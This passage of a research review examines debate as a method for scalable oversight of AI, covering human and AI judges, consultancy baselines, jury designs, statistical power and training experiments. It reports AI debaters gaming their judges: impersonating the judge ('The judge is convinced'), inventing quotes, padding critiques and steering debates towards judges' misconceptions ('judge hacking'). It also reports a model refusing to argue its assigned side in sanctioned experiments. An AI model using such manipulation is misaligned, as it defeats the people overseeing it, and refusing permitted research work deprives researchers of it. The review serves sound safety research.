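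The judge in the consultancy faced an expert defending the wrong answer and needed 11 rounds. The judge asked what the other side would quote, then asked for the opening and closing lines of the story, and then for Pashkov's own thoughts. The expert cooperated with almost every request but never mentioned the invoice in the car. The judge suspected something was missing but still chose the wrong answer, with 60 percent confidence.

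Persistent questioning could expose a consultant's false claim. In a story about people who have their bodies altered to live on other planets, a consultant claimed that the main benefit was superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quoted passages and asked for the missing text. The consultant filled most of one gap but left out seven words. The judge insisted on seeing them, and the consultant supplied "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The story then explains that convicts did it to shorten their sentences, which was the correct answer. Michael and colleagues say such successes were unusual in consultancy.

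In these debates the judge chose a disputed point and made both sides address it, which OpenAI's rules left to the debaters. A judge can do this when the whole exchange fits on a page or two and anyone can understand the dispute, but a judge listening to Barnes's two physicists may not know what to ask.

The NYU team didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but its questions gave little opportunity for them. An honest debater could reread the story, find what contradicted the opponent, and explain it without a long chain of reasoning. Some dishonest debaters also gave up. One, in the random sample, ended by asking whether the judge had "considered voting for me because it would make me happy". The researchers acknowledge that such weak play may partly explain the high accuracy.

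### Why the studies disagree

| Feature | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One argument each | Argument and rebuttal | Until the judge stops |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Quotes only |
| Judge's questions | None | None | Every round |
| Debaters | Experienced writers | Professional writers | Mostly competitive debaters |
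| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | Same people as the debaters |
| Judges' incentives | Bonus for correct answers | Bonus based on confidence | Hourly pay and a leaderboard |
| Comparison | Story with or without quotes | Story and quotes | One expert |

The two studies used different baselines, so they contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and quotes chosen by both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether a second expert helps a judge who would otherwise depend on one. In consultancy, the judge sees only the evidence that one side chose or that questioning brings out, and missing evidence was the main cause of error. Debate may therefore have done better largely because it supplied quotes from both sides, which the comparison condition in Parrish and colleagues'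 study also did. Michael and colleagues had no group that saw both sides' quotes without the arguments.

A second turn is the only one of these differences that researchers came close to testing separately with people, and it didn't help. But that test used a single fixed rebuttal, whose writer could lie knowing that no reply would follow. The NYU debates were open-ended, so debaters always had to expect another round.

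Hiding the story probably made a large difference. Michael and colleagues suspect that the earlier judges learned more from skimming the story than from the arguments. Carro and colleagues, who studied debates between AI systems, also tentatively think that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack. In the pilot for the two-turn study, judges gave their first answers without seeing the story, some with only the quotes and some with the arguments too. Parrish and colleagues reported how long these judges took but not how accurate they were with and without the arguments, which could have helped settle the question.

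No one has measured the effect of the judge's questions either. Michael and colleagues piloted debates in which the judge stayed silent, but they gave no accuracy figures. Debaters repeated themselves because they couldn't tell whether they had answered a point, judges were left with basic confusions, and debates often ended too soon. No one varied the debaters' skill or the incentives while keeping the rest of the format the same.

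Researchers have since used AI debaters to separate the value of hearing both sides from the value of rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) included double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. A one-turn debate has exactly the same format for the judge, yet an AI judge was more accurate with models trained to win debates than with models trained as consultants. The prospect of facing an opponent had apparently changed how the models argued, even though neither could reply. If people react the same way, a test that only adds or removes a rebuttal would miss part of the effect of debate.

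## Human judges and AI debaters

Language models can hold the same debate hundreds of times. They may also know more than the judge about nearly every subject, whereas the NYU students knew more only about a story the judge hadn't read. Several groups have therefore used models as debaters and kept people as judges. None of these debates were recursive, but the results are relevant to branching debates in one respect, because a judge at a leaf also has to choose between two conflicting claims about an unfamiliar subject.

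### Choosing the most persuasive argument

When GPT-4 debated in Michael and colleagues' study, it argued poorly, and judges did no better with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of stories and again hid the text from the judge. To get better arguments, the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each and used the one the model rated most likely to persuade a judge.

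Each debate lasted three rounds, and in each round the two debaters wrote at the same time, up to 150 words each. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so judges read at most 900 words of argument either way. As in the NYU debates, the software marked verified quotes. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions, without considering their accuracy.

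These judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate, 78 percent with consultancy, and 60 percent when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous. They therefore expected people who could read the whole story to score above 89 percent, the figure for the dataset's hard questions overall. The selection also makes the 88 percent hard to compare with the 84 percent from the NYU debates between people, which included some ambiguous questions.

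To study the effect of persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters built from four models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They rated each debater by how often it won, as in chess. Debaters had higher ratings when they defended correct answers than when they defended wrong ones, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. In debates between two copies of the same model, the judge was therefore more accurate when the model was more persuasive. In consultancy, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Choosing the best from a larger number of versions of each argument helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct ones.

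This supports the NYU team's suspicion that better debaters make debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. But the tournament's judge was a language model, so the result is only indirect evidence of how people respond to more persuasive debaters.

### Models that lie badly

Debaters who have read a story the judge can't see have one specific advantage over the judge. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024), by David Rein, describes an attempt to test debate with a much broader expertise gap. Judges who couldn't program saw a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. They could question the models arguing about the answer and use a search engine.

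Five people, all of whom had worked on Khan and colleagues' debates, took part in two small pilots. GPT-4-Turbo argued about fairly easy functions in the first, and Claude 3 Opus argued about harder ones in the second. Judges were right in 8 of 10 debates in each pilot. In consultancy, they were right 10 out of 10 times in the first pilot and 9 out of 10 in the second. Across both pilots, they were right 16 out of 20 times in debate and 19 out of 20 in consultancy. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a third of the time.

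Rein wrote, "I don't see this as a negative result for debate". He had included consultancy partly to check whether the experiment was valid. If a lone dishonest expert can't fool the judge, there is no expertise gap to exploit and nothing for an opponent to protect the judge from. The models were bad at defending wrong answers. In one example, a function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in a text, and the text was "Hello world". A consultant who had to defend the answer 1 claimed that the text met the condition through a "unique, conceptual logic embedded within the function". The judge asked for evidence, got only similar claims and chose 0.

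Claude 3 Opus refused to argue if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. Harder questions reduced this problem, but the model then made mistakes even when it defended correct answers. The score of 9 out of 10 in the second pilot is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published averages imply that only two of those ten consultants defended a wrong answer. A judge who agreed with every consultant would have scored 8 out of 10.

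Both mistaken verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, which turns a number into a string of digits. As published, it returns 222 for the inputs 8 and 3. The other answer, 22, is 8 written in base 3, and the function appears to be intended for that conversion. However, it subtracts 3 from the number on each pass instead of dividing by 3.

A branching debate might have handled this question better. The debaters could have narrowed it down to the number's value after the first step, which is 5 if the function subtracts and 2 if it divides. A judge could settle that by looking up one symbol, without understanding the rest of the program. Something similar happened by accident in the second pilot, when a consultant's explanation included the claim that 14 is less than 5. The judge couldn't follow the code but knew that this was false.

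Other judges relied on weaker clues. One believed a consultant who "provided the same evidence no matter how I asked questions". The consultant's answer was correct, but a well-prepared liar could be just as consistent. Judges also made little use of the search engine, and some searched for the name of a variable, which means nothing outside the function. Rein considered this discouraging, because a capable dishonest debater could in principle invent perfectly consistent false rules for the programming language, which only an outside source would expose.

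### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of these stories and functions had little reason to prefer one answer before the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had firm views. They recruited 34 judges who accepted the mainstream science and 34 who were sceptical of it. The judges assessed factual claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued for one or both sides over three rounds, citing sources, and judges could ask questions between rounds.

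Judges' general outlook was a poor predictor of how accurately they judged particular claims. Before hearing any arguments, mainstream judges were right in about 64 percent of sessions and sceptical judges in about 61 percent. Someone who believes that masks work may not know whether homemade cloth masks are worse than surgical masks at blocking aerosols.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from mainstream judges, who were 71 percent accurate after debate and 56 percent after consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both methods, and their 4.7-point advantage with debate wasn't statistically significant. In the final version of the paper, which adds claims about climate change, Rahman et al. put debate's overall advantage at 4 to 10 percent.

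Carro and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which people hold a view but know little about the subject. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and mirror-image molecules. Before each debate, participants said which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up when it concluded that such flight wasn't viable.

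Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over the specific statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each had to stay consistent with the general belief behind its side, so that they couldn't drift towards the same position in different words. Participants read the finished debate, couldn't question the debaters and weren't allowed to look anything up. Each person judged only one debate. The study comprised five experiments and 507 human decisions, though the group sizes in the results tables add up to 493:

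| What participants did | Number | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, answered the same question again | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, answered a related question | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0 | 63.0 | 0.118 |
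| Read a debate before a discussion with two AI judges | 105 | 50.5 | 54.3 | 1.0 |

The main result is the rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Some of it may be luck, because this group started well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. People in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and answered the same question again before talking to anyone, and their gains were smaller. Pooled across all 324 people who did this, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. The gain is 10 points instead of 16, but the evidence for it is stronger. Of the 83 people who changed their answer, 58 changed to the correct one.

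The third row tests whether a debate about one question helps people answer another on the same topic. For example, after a debate about the 1970s ban, participants might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit appears to transfer, since accuracy after the debate was about the same as when people answered the original question. But accuracy on the related questions was not significantly above chance. The data are also too imprecise to show that the two groups did equally well, since they are consistent with anything from a 15-point disadvantage to a 13-point advantage. And because people answered different questions before and after the debate, part of the 8-point rise could be due to the later questions being easier.

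This kind of transfer would matter if a judge had to work out what a settled leaf claim implies about the rest of the argument. The rules of a branching debate are meant to make that inference unnecessary, because the debaters have already agreed on how the disputed claim affects the root claim.

### Keeping a correct answer

Overall accuracy hides what debate did for these judges. From the published figures one can work out how often people abandoned a correct answer and how often they corrected a wrong one:

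| Judges and method | Abandoned a correct answer (%) | Corrected a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, debate | 13 | 43 |
| Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, consultancy | 36 | 42 |
| Carro and colleagues' judges, debate (pooled) | 16 | 35 |
| Carro and colleagues' judges, consultancy | 44 | 41 |

In both studies, debate's whole advantage over consultancy was that fewer people abandoned a correct answer. It didn't correct more mistakes. In Carro and colleagues' study, consultants changed people's answers about equally often whether they had started out right or wrong, as one would expect if people couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. An opposing debater apparently gave those who started out right a reason to keep their answer.

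Consultancy also raised confidence more than debate did, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, although accuracy fell slightly. Confidence after a debate was more informative. In a pool of people who had read debates, 61 percent were right overall, compared with 75 percent of those whose confidence was at least 85, who made up little more than a quarter of the pool. Even their confidence was too unreliable to support the near-certainty that judges needed at many leaves of the honest physics arguments.

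### Evidence the judge can check

Judges were far more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates, at 88 percent, than in Carro and colleagues', at less than 60. The studies differ in many ways, and no experiment has tested those differences separately, but one that stands out is that Khan and colleagues' debaters could use verified quotes, which both sides and the judge had to accept. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains the results of experiments with hidden texts similarly, as debate bringing out evidence the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues' participants had no comparable evidence to rely on. In the debate about supersonic flight, someone who had never heard of Concorde could only guess whether to believe the side that said it had begun commercial service in 1976 or the side that denied anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use.

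Recursion would probably have led straight to the disagreement over whether Concorde carried passengers. That question is short, clear and easy to look up, but it makes a good leaf only if the judge is allowed to look it up. If two debaters contradict each other about a fact and the judge has no access to evidence, splitting the claim further doesn't help.

The statements were another weakness. Carro and colleagues wrote them from sources they considered reliable but had no specialists check them. They also describe their questions as simple in structure, because the difficulty came from unfamiliar content rather than long chains of reasoning. Their results therefore provide little evidence about arguments that need to be split into parts.

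### Mistakes a dishonest debater can aim for

Averages such as 58 or 88 percent describe how judges do on questions the experimenters picked. In a branching debate, the debaters influence which claim the judge decides, so a dishonest debater can try to steer the debate towards claims the judge is likely to get wrong. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse this problem, called judge hacking, in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* and argue that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

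Systematic errors are much worse than random ones. Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves, all sound, and a judge would wrongly reject 10 of them because of a fixed misconception. If someone picked a leaf at random, the judge would make a mistake only 1 percent of the time. But a debater who has learned the judge's misconceptions can go directly to one of those 10 leaves and win against a sound argument, even though the honest debater has made no mistake that she could correct. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for honest debaters doesn't rule this out, because it takes the human verdicts on the leaves as given.

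A debater trying to exploit a judge would probably target beliefs like the ones Carro and colleagues measured. Before the debates, people's answers to specific questions matched their general beliefs about the topic 67 percent of the time. A debater who knew what a judge believed about supersonic flight could often predict which claims that judge would get wrong. In these experiments, the debaters didn't know the judges' beliefs and hadn't been trained against them, so the results don't show how much damage this could do. There are early signs of models trying to exploit AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained without an opponent learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced".

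Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a possible remedy, provided the jurors are diverse. In the example, suppose three jurors decide each leaf by majority, and each would wrongly reject 10 of the 1,000 leaves. If their misconceptions are unrelated, the expected number of leaves that a majority would wrongly reject is only about 0.3, so the dishonest debater will usually find nothing to exploit. If they all share the same misconceptions, he still has 10 leaves to choose from. He needs only one such leaf, so larger arguments are harder to protect. With three independent jurors, an argument with 100,000 leaves would contain about 30 that a majority would wrongly reject.

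### What the jury tests found

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. For the simplest, they used existing data, forming 72 groups of three from people who had independently judged the same debate and counting their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. When the researchers weighted each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy was 45.8 percent before the debate and 65.3 percent after it. Both gains were significant, and 65.3 percent was the best result for human judges in the study.

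Voting added only a little to this. Single judges who read a debate were right 58.6 percent of the time. If three such judges make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 62.8 percent of the time, which is almost exactly what the study found. Weighting the votes by confidence then made a net difference of two groups out of 72. With single judges at 58.6 percent, a majority would need more than 50 independent judges per question to be right 90 percent of the time.

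Discussion didn't make people more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead deliberated with two AI judges that held opposing views, their accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which wasn't a significant change.

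The finding about minorities who give up correct answers comes from juries made up only of AI judges. The researchers told some judges to start from a true general belief and others from a false one, so that each panel had a known majority. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer in 25.8 percent of cases and adopted a correct answer in 17.7 percent. With seven judges, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 percent. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong, even though they were more confident.

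Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive under such conditions, which would count against the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the difference between correct and incorrect minorities was not significant after correcting for the study's many tests. The researchers acknowledge that it could also arise if models hold more firmly to the false beliefs they were told to adopt. The evidence that judges conform to the majority, right or wrong, is much stronger. When a panel had to reach a consensus, 54 percent of minority judges changed their answer, compared with 5 percent of majority judges.

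In panels of different models with different assigned personas, by contrast, minorities adopted correct answers more often than they abandoned them, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The experiment changed the models and the personas together, so it can't show which helped. For juries that decide leaves, these results favour counting independent votes before any discussion. It is still unknown whether human jurors differ enough from one another, because nobody has tested human juries against debaters who look for misconceptions the jurors share.

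### When deferring looks like oversight

In all these comparisons, the consultant argues for the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores around 50 percent. If the consultant instead gives the answer it considers right, the same judge can score very well.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues in which people chatted with a language model to answer hard test questions. People working with the model had done better than either people or the model alone, and Bowman and colleagues attributed this partly to how people questioned the model. But on questions about factual knowledge, longer conversations were associated with worse results. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none.

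This pattern fits a much simpler strategy of answering when you know and accepting the model's answer when you don't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 percent of a set of two-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 65 percent. The model is right on 75 percent of all the questions, and on 75 percent of those the person can't answer. Together they score 82.5 percent, better than either alone, even though the person never evaluates anything the model says. Once the model also knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the model. In either case, the person would accept any lie about a question they couldn't answer.

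Recchia and colleagues tested people without this advantage by using questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, that few participants could answer unaided. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model whose initial answers were right 75 percent of the time. The half who first read arguments for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate, scored 73 percent. The other half scored 69 percent, so both groups scored below the model.

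Results for the questions the model got wrong are more encouraging. In an extended version of the paper from 2025, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on these questions than those who hadn't. This finding was exploratory, but it fits a calculation from Rahman and colleagues' consultancies. Their judges were right in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant defended the correct side and in 37 percent when the consultant defended the wrong one. If judges had reacted the same way to a consultant who was right 70 percent of the time, consultancy would have matched debate's 70 percent accuracy. With a more reliable consultant, consultancy would have been more accurate than debate.

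When the model is wrong, however, judges' accuracy would be 37 percent with consultancy and perhaps 70 percent with debate, though these claims may also be harder to debate. An experiment that reports only average accuracy can therefore make debate look useless with a reliable model, even if debate catches many of the model's errors. It can also make debate look better than it is if the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which an oversight method had beaten a consultant free to choose its own answer.

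Their main experiment gave people more time, with 106 freelancers each working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw the model's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes and then gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. People got 73 percent of the questions right with the list and 74 percent without it, again about the same as the model alone. Both groups became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong.

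Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that "there was no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A sound leaf supports the same kind of inference, which is only as reliable as the search for contrary evidence. These people knew little about the subjects, and on the questions the model got wrong, specialists thought only 39 percent of its suggestions were likely to point a layperson towards the right answer. In a branching debate, an expert opponent would do the searching instead.

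## What these designs can and cannot show

An expert opponent protects the judge only if they find the flaw nearly every time. Showing that they do takes many debates, and the tests so far have been small. The tests also differ from the intended use of debate in ways that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

### How many debates it takes

Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time. A perfect score on ten debates is poor evidence of beating that target, because a format that is right exactly 90 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of achieving it. The chance of a perfect score falls below 5 percent only at 29 debates, so an experimenter needs 29 debates without an error to say with 95 percent confidence that accuracy exceeds 90 percent. With one error, the experimenter needs 46 debates, and with two, 61.

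Even a good format would usually fail the 29-debate test, since one with a true accuracy of 95 percent would get all 29 right only 23 percent of the time. An experimenter would need about 180 debates to have an 80 percent chance of showing that such a format is more than 90 percent accurate. Testing judges on the leaves can take even more trials, because some leaves in the honest physics arguments required judges to be at least 99 percent sure. Showing that judges are right that often takes 299 decisions without an error.

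Ought's judges got 34 of 49 film-review trees right at depth 2, which is compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 55 to 80 percent. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. The range is valid only if Ought fixed its settings beforehand, but it picked the best ones after seeing the data. It had set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but the set-up had changed too much for the comparison to be useful. Ought could have avoided testing its settings on the data used to pick them by choosing them on half of the trees and testing them on the other half. The test sample would then have been even smaller, and a score of 17 out of 25, for example, is compatible with anything from 48 to 83 percent.

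Comparing two formats takes more debates than measuring one. If debate raises accuracy from 74 percent with consultancy to 84 percent, as it seemed to in the NYU study by Michael and colleagues, an experimenter needs about 260 sessions of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That study had 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people, which gave it roughly an even chance. When a difference is significant in a study of that size, the estimate is probably too large, because a smaller one wouldn't have been significant. Recursion may well add less to an unbranched debate than a second expert adds to consultancy, and detecting a rise from 84 to 89 percent would take about 730 debates in each format.

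Carro and colleagues calculated beforehand that 200 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and they recruited 507. Even so, their debate group finished only 9 percentage points above their consultancy group, with a margin of error of about 15 points. (Comparing how much each group improved is more favourable to debate, because the debate group happened to start lower.)

These calculations treat every debate as independent evidence, but in OpenAI's work a small group debated a few favourite physics problems many times. If 29 correct verdicts came from three problems, they would mainly show that debate works on those three. Ought's 2,722 judgments likewise concerned only 49 arguments.

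### Rules that changed between debates

As Barnes acknowledged, "experiments" was a strong word for the OpenAI work. The team kept changing its rules and planned to introduce harder questions once the rules held up. This is a good way to find faults in the rules, but a tally of wins would mean very little because it would mix results from different rules and levels of difficulty.

The final rules also had an advantage on the cases that had shaped them. For example, the team introduced cross-examination after the iceberg debate, then used the same iceberg example to explain how it helps. This illustrates the rule, but testing it would require new questions and a dishonest debater who had studied the rule and practised against it.

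Exploratory work can still show that a fault exists, since one example is enough if a reader can follow the trick and see why the rules allow it. Claims about how widely a trick works need more evidence. Barnes told AXRP that the team had come up with a number of obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that people could get good at making them with practice. She added that others shouldn't necessarily be convinced by this.

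The two main sources of evidence on branching arguments weren't fully independent. William Saunders worked on Ought's film-review experiment and later built the web interface for Barnes and Christiano's 2020 debates, and Barnes commented on a draft of Ought's report. The two projects may therefore share assumptions about what a good argument tree looks like.

### Different kinds of expertise gap

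A judge can know less than the debaters because they have read something she hasn't, because she lacks a skill such as programming, or because they are generally more capable. In an update on its 2023 debate research, Anthropic similarly distinguished "information asymmetry" from "capability asymmetry". It thought capability asymmetry was probably closer to what overseers will eventually face, but that information asymmetry was easier to study with the models of the time.

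When the text is hidden from the judge, the debaters mostly need to quote the right passage. Once she has read that Pashkov planted an invoice in a stolen car, she can draw the conclusion herself. A judge who can't program already has the whole function in front of her, so more quotes won't help. She needs the debaters to explain it or to find a step she can judge without knowing how to program. If the debaters are generally more capable than the judge, she may not follow even a clear explanation, or notice that it has left something out.

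The 84 percent accuracy in the NYU debates and the 88 percent with AI debaters both come from debates about stories hidden from the judge. They are good evidence that opposing debaters bring out relevant passages, but they provide little evidence about whether a judge can follow a dispute over reasoning. In a talk, Michael described the NYU result as support for using debate on hard tasks, but noted that it covered only one domain.

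Researchers have tested debate with nothing hidden mostly by using AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, which was a copy of the same model, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether it was correct. The comparison was consultancy in which the first model defended its own answer. The gains below are on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers:

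| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved by debater alone (%) | Solved by judge alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

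The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the programming results. The first pair, with a gap of 8.5 points, gained from debate, while the second, with a gap of 13.2, didn't. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. But human experiments could easily measure whether debaters are better than judges at telling correct claims from incorrect ones by having both assess the same claims separately before the debate.

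AI judges may also react differently from people. In Carro and colleagues' study, people became more accurate after reading debates, and so did GPT-5.2, which improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. But Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The researchers tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between debaters and judge is neither very small nor very large. However, they didn't vary this gap directly, and their human judges benefited even though they presumably faced the largest gap.

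### One game and a trained strategy

The theoretical case for debate concerns play at equilibrium, which AI debaters are supposed to approach by playing many games in training. Human participants play a few dozen games at most, usually for hourly pay or a place on a leaderboard.

A person's failure to win dishonestly is therefore weak evidence that the rules are safe. Suppose a set of rules has a 50 percent chance of having a fault, and a skilled person who looks for a fault has a 20 percent chance of finding it if it exists. If she finds nothing, the probability of a fault drops only to 44 percent. If five people search independently and all fail, it drops to 25 percent. An AI system trained on the same game for thousands of rounds might still find the fault. But if a person does win dishonestly, a capable AI system could presumably learn the same trick. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised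 this asymmetry with Barnes, who agreed that human tests couldn't provide strong assurance. She hoped to supplement them with arguments that particular rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy.

A dishonest win does not prove that the debate rules are faulty. The honest debater may have lost because she was tired, missed a passage or explained herself badly, and training might remove those weaknesses. Suppose dishonest players win 15 percent of debates under sound rules, because of such mistakes, and 30 percent under faulty ones. A single dishonest win then raises the probability of a fault only from 50 to 67 percent.

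The cause of a loss often shows whether the rules were to blame, though win counts alone do not. A stronger honest player could have won some of the NYU debates that were lost because a key passage never came up. But in the iceberg debate, even pointing out the shift in meaning didn't reliably convince judges. After each dishonest win, experimenters could ask new experts to write the best honest reply they can, without a time limit, and then show the replies to new judges. If none of the replies convinces them, the rules or the judge are probably at fault.

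Training would also strengthen the dishonest debater. Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for answers to questions about hidden stories, and trained the judge alongside them. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 percent over 50 training steps. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the honest or the dishonest debater was stronger, but showed no clear trend when both got stronger together. Khan and colleagues' later tournament found one. Human experiments should therefore at least match debaters by skill and have them swap sides, or they may measure who argued better.

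Human experiments also settle in advance which debater is honest, whereas training relies on the pursuit of wins to make debaters honest.

### What optimising AI debaters has shown

In 2026 several groups put AI debaters under training pressure, which human experiments lack. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the largest test, by Google DeepMind. One model played both "Alice", who solved competition mathematics problems, and "Bob", who criticised her solutions. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

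When Alice trained without her opponent, Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained comments in which she impersonated the judge or Bob. With Bob, accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near its peak, compared with a peak of 72.6 percent without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between Alice's peak without Bob and that result. Avoiding the later decline matters more than the modestly higher peak, because nobody would know when to stop training on a task without known answers.

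Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. In early trials without a word limit, his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited his critiques to 50 to 150 words, which kept training stable but left him less room to explain a subtle error. OpenAI's debaters had a similar problem with their 250-character limit. When the researchers weakened the judge further, Bob invented quotes from Alice's solutions. Letting Alice reply made up for part of the judge's weakness.

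Some versions of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because attacks were rewarded. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers' blog post of the same name as their paper, compares him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth. The researchers can tolerate this because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. A human experiment that scores the judge's verdicts does not measure the quality of that first answer. In a similar project that *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses, answers became more accurate even as the critic got better at exploiting the judge with spurious objections.

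Another of DeepMind's tests supports the worry that honest debaters may know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded him for doing so himself, but he made only slow progress when they rewarded him for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. This may be partly because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, so it might have to solve the problem itself even after spotting a flaw in the reasoning. Under recursive rules, the flaw alone could settle the debate.

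Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that requires less computation. For each of 28 questions, it generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then calculated what would happen if each player always submitted the attempt the judge liked best out of a set number, such as ten. On programming problems, choosing solutions this way without a critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic prevented the loss of accuracy. A rebuttal round helped further on programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on formal proofs.

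Choosing the most effective critique instead of an ordinary one made no detectable difference. This may mean that a critic doesn't need much training, or that the selection was too weak and the questions too few to show a benefit. Best-of-N selection also works on each question separately, so unlike training, it can't find a trick that fools the judge on every question. Its cost multiplies with every round, so deep recursion would be very expensive. One question with rebuttals took about 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost around $500.

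None of these studies used argument trees, and all of them relied on AI judges. DeepMind's researchers note that their judge and debaters were similar models, and that people overseeing a much more capable system may fail in different ways. The experiments show that debaters under pressure find weaknesses that a few untrained games might not reveal. It is still unknown how such debaters would affect a person judging a single leaf of an argument tree.

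### Separating recursion from debate

No study has compared branching and unbranched debates on the same questions. This comparison would require long arguments with flaws in known places. Questions about whether an application satisfies a long set of rules would work well, because changing one detail can reverse the answer. Each argument tree could have four levels, with three subclaims under every claim, giving 81 leaves. A judge with ten minutes would have about seven seconds per leaf, too little time to check them all.

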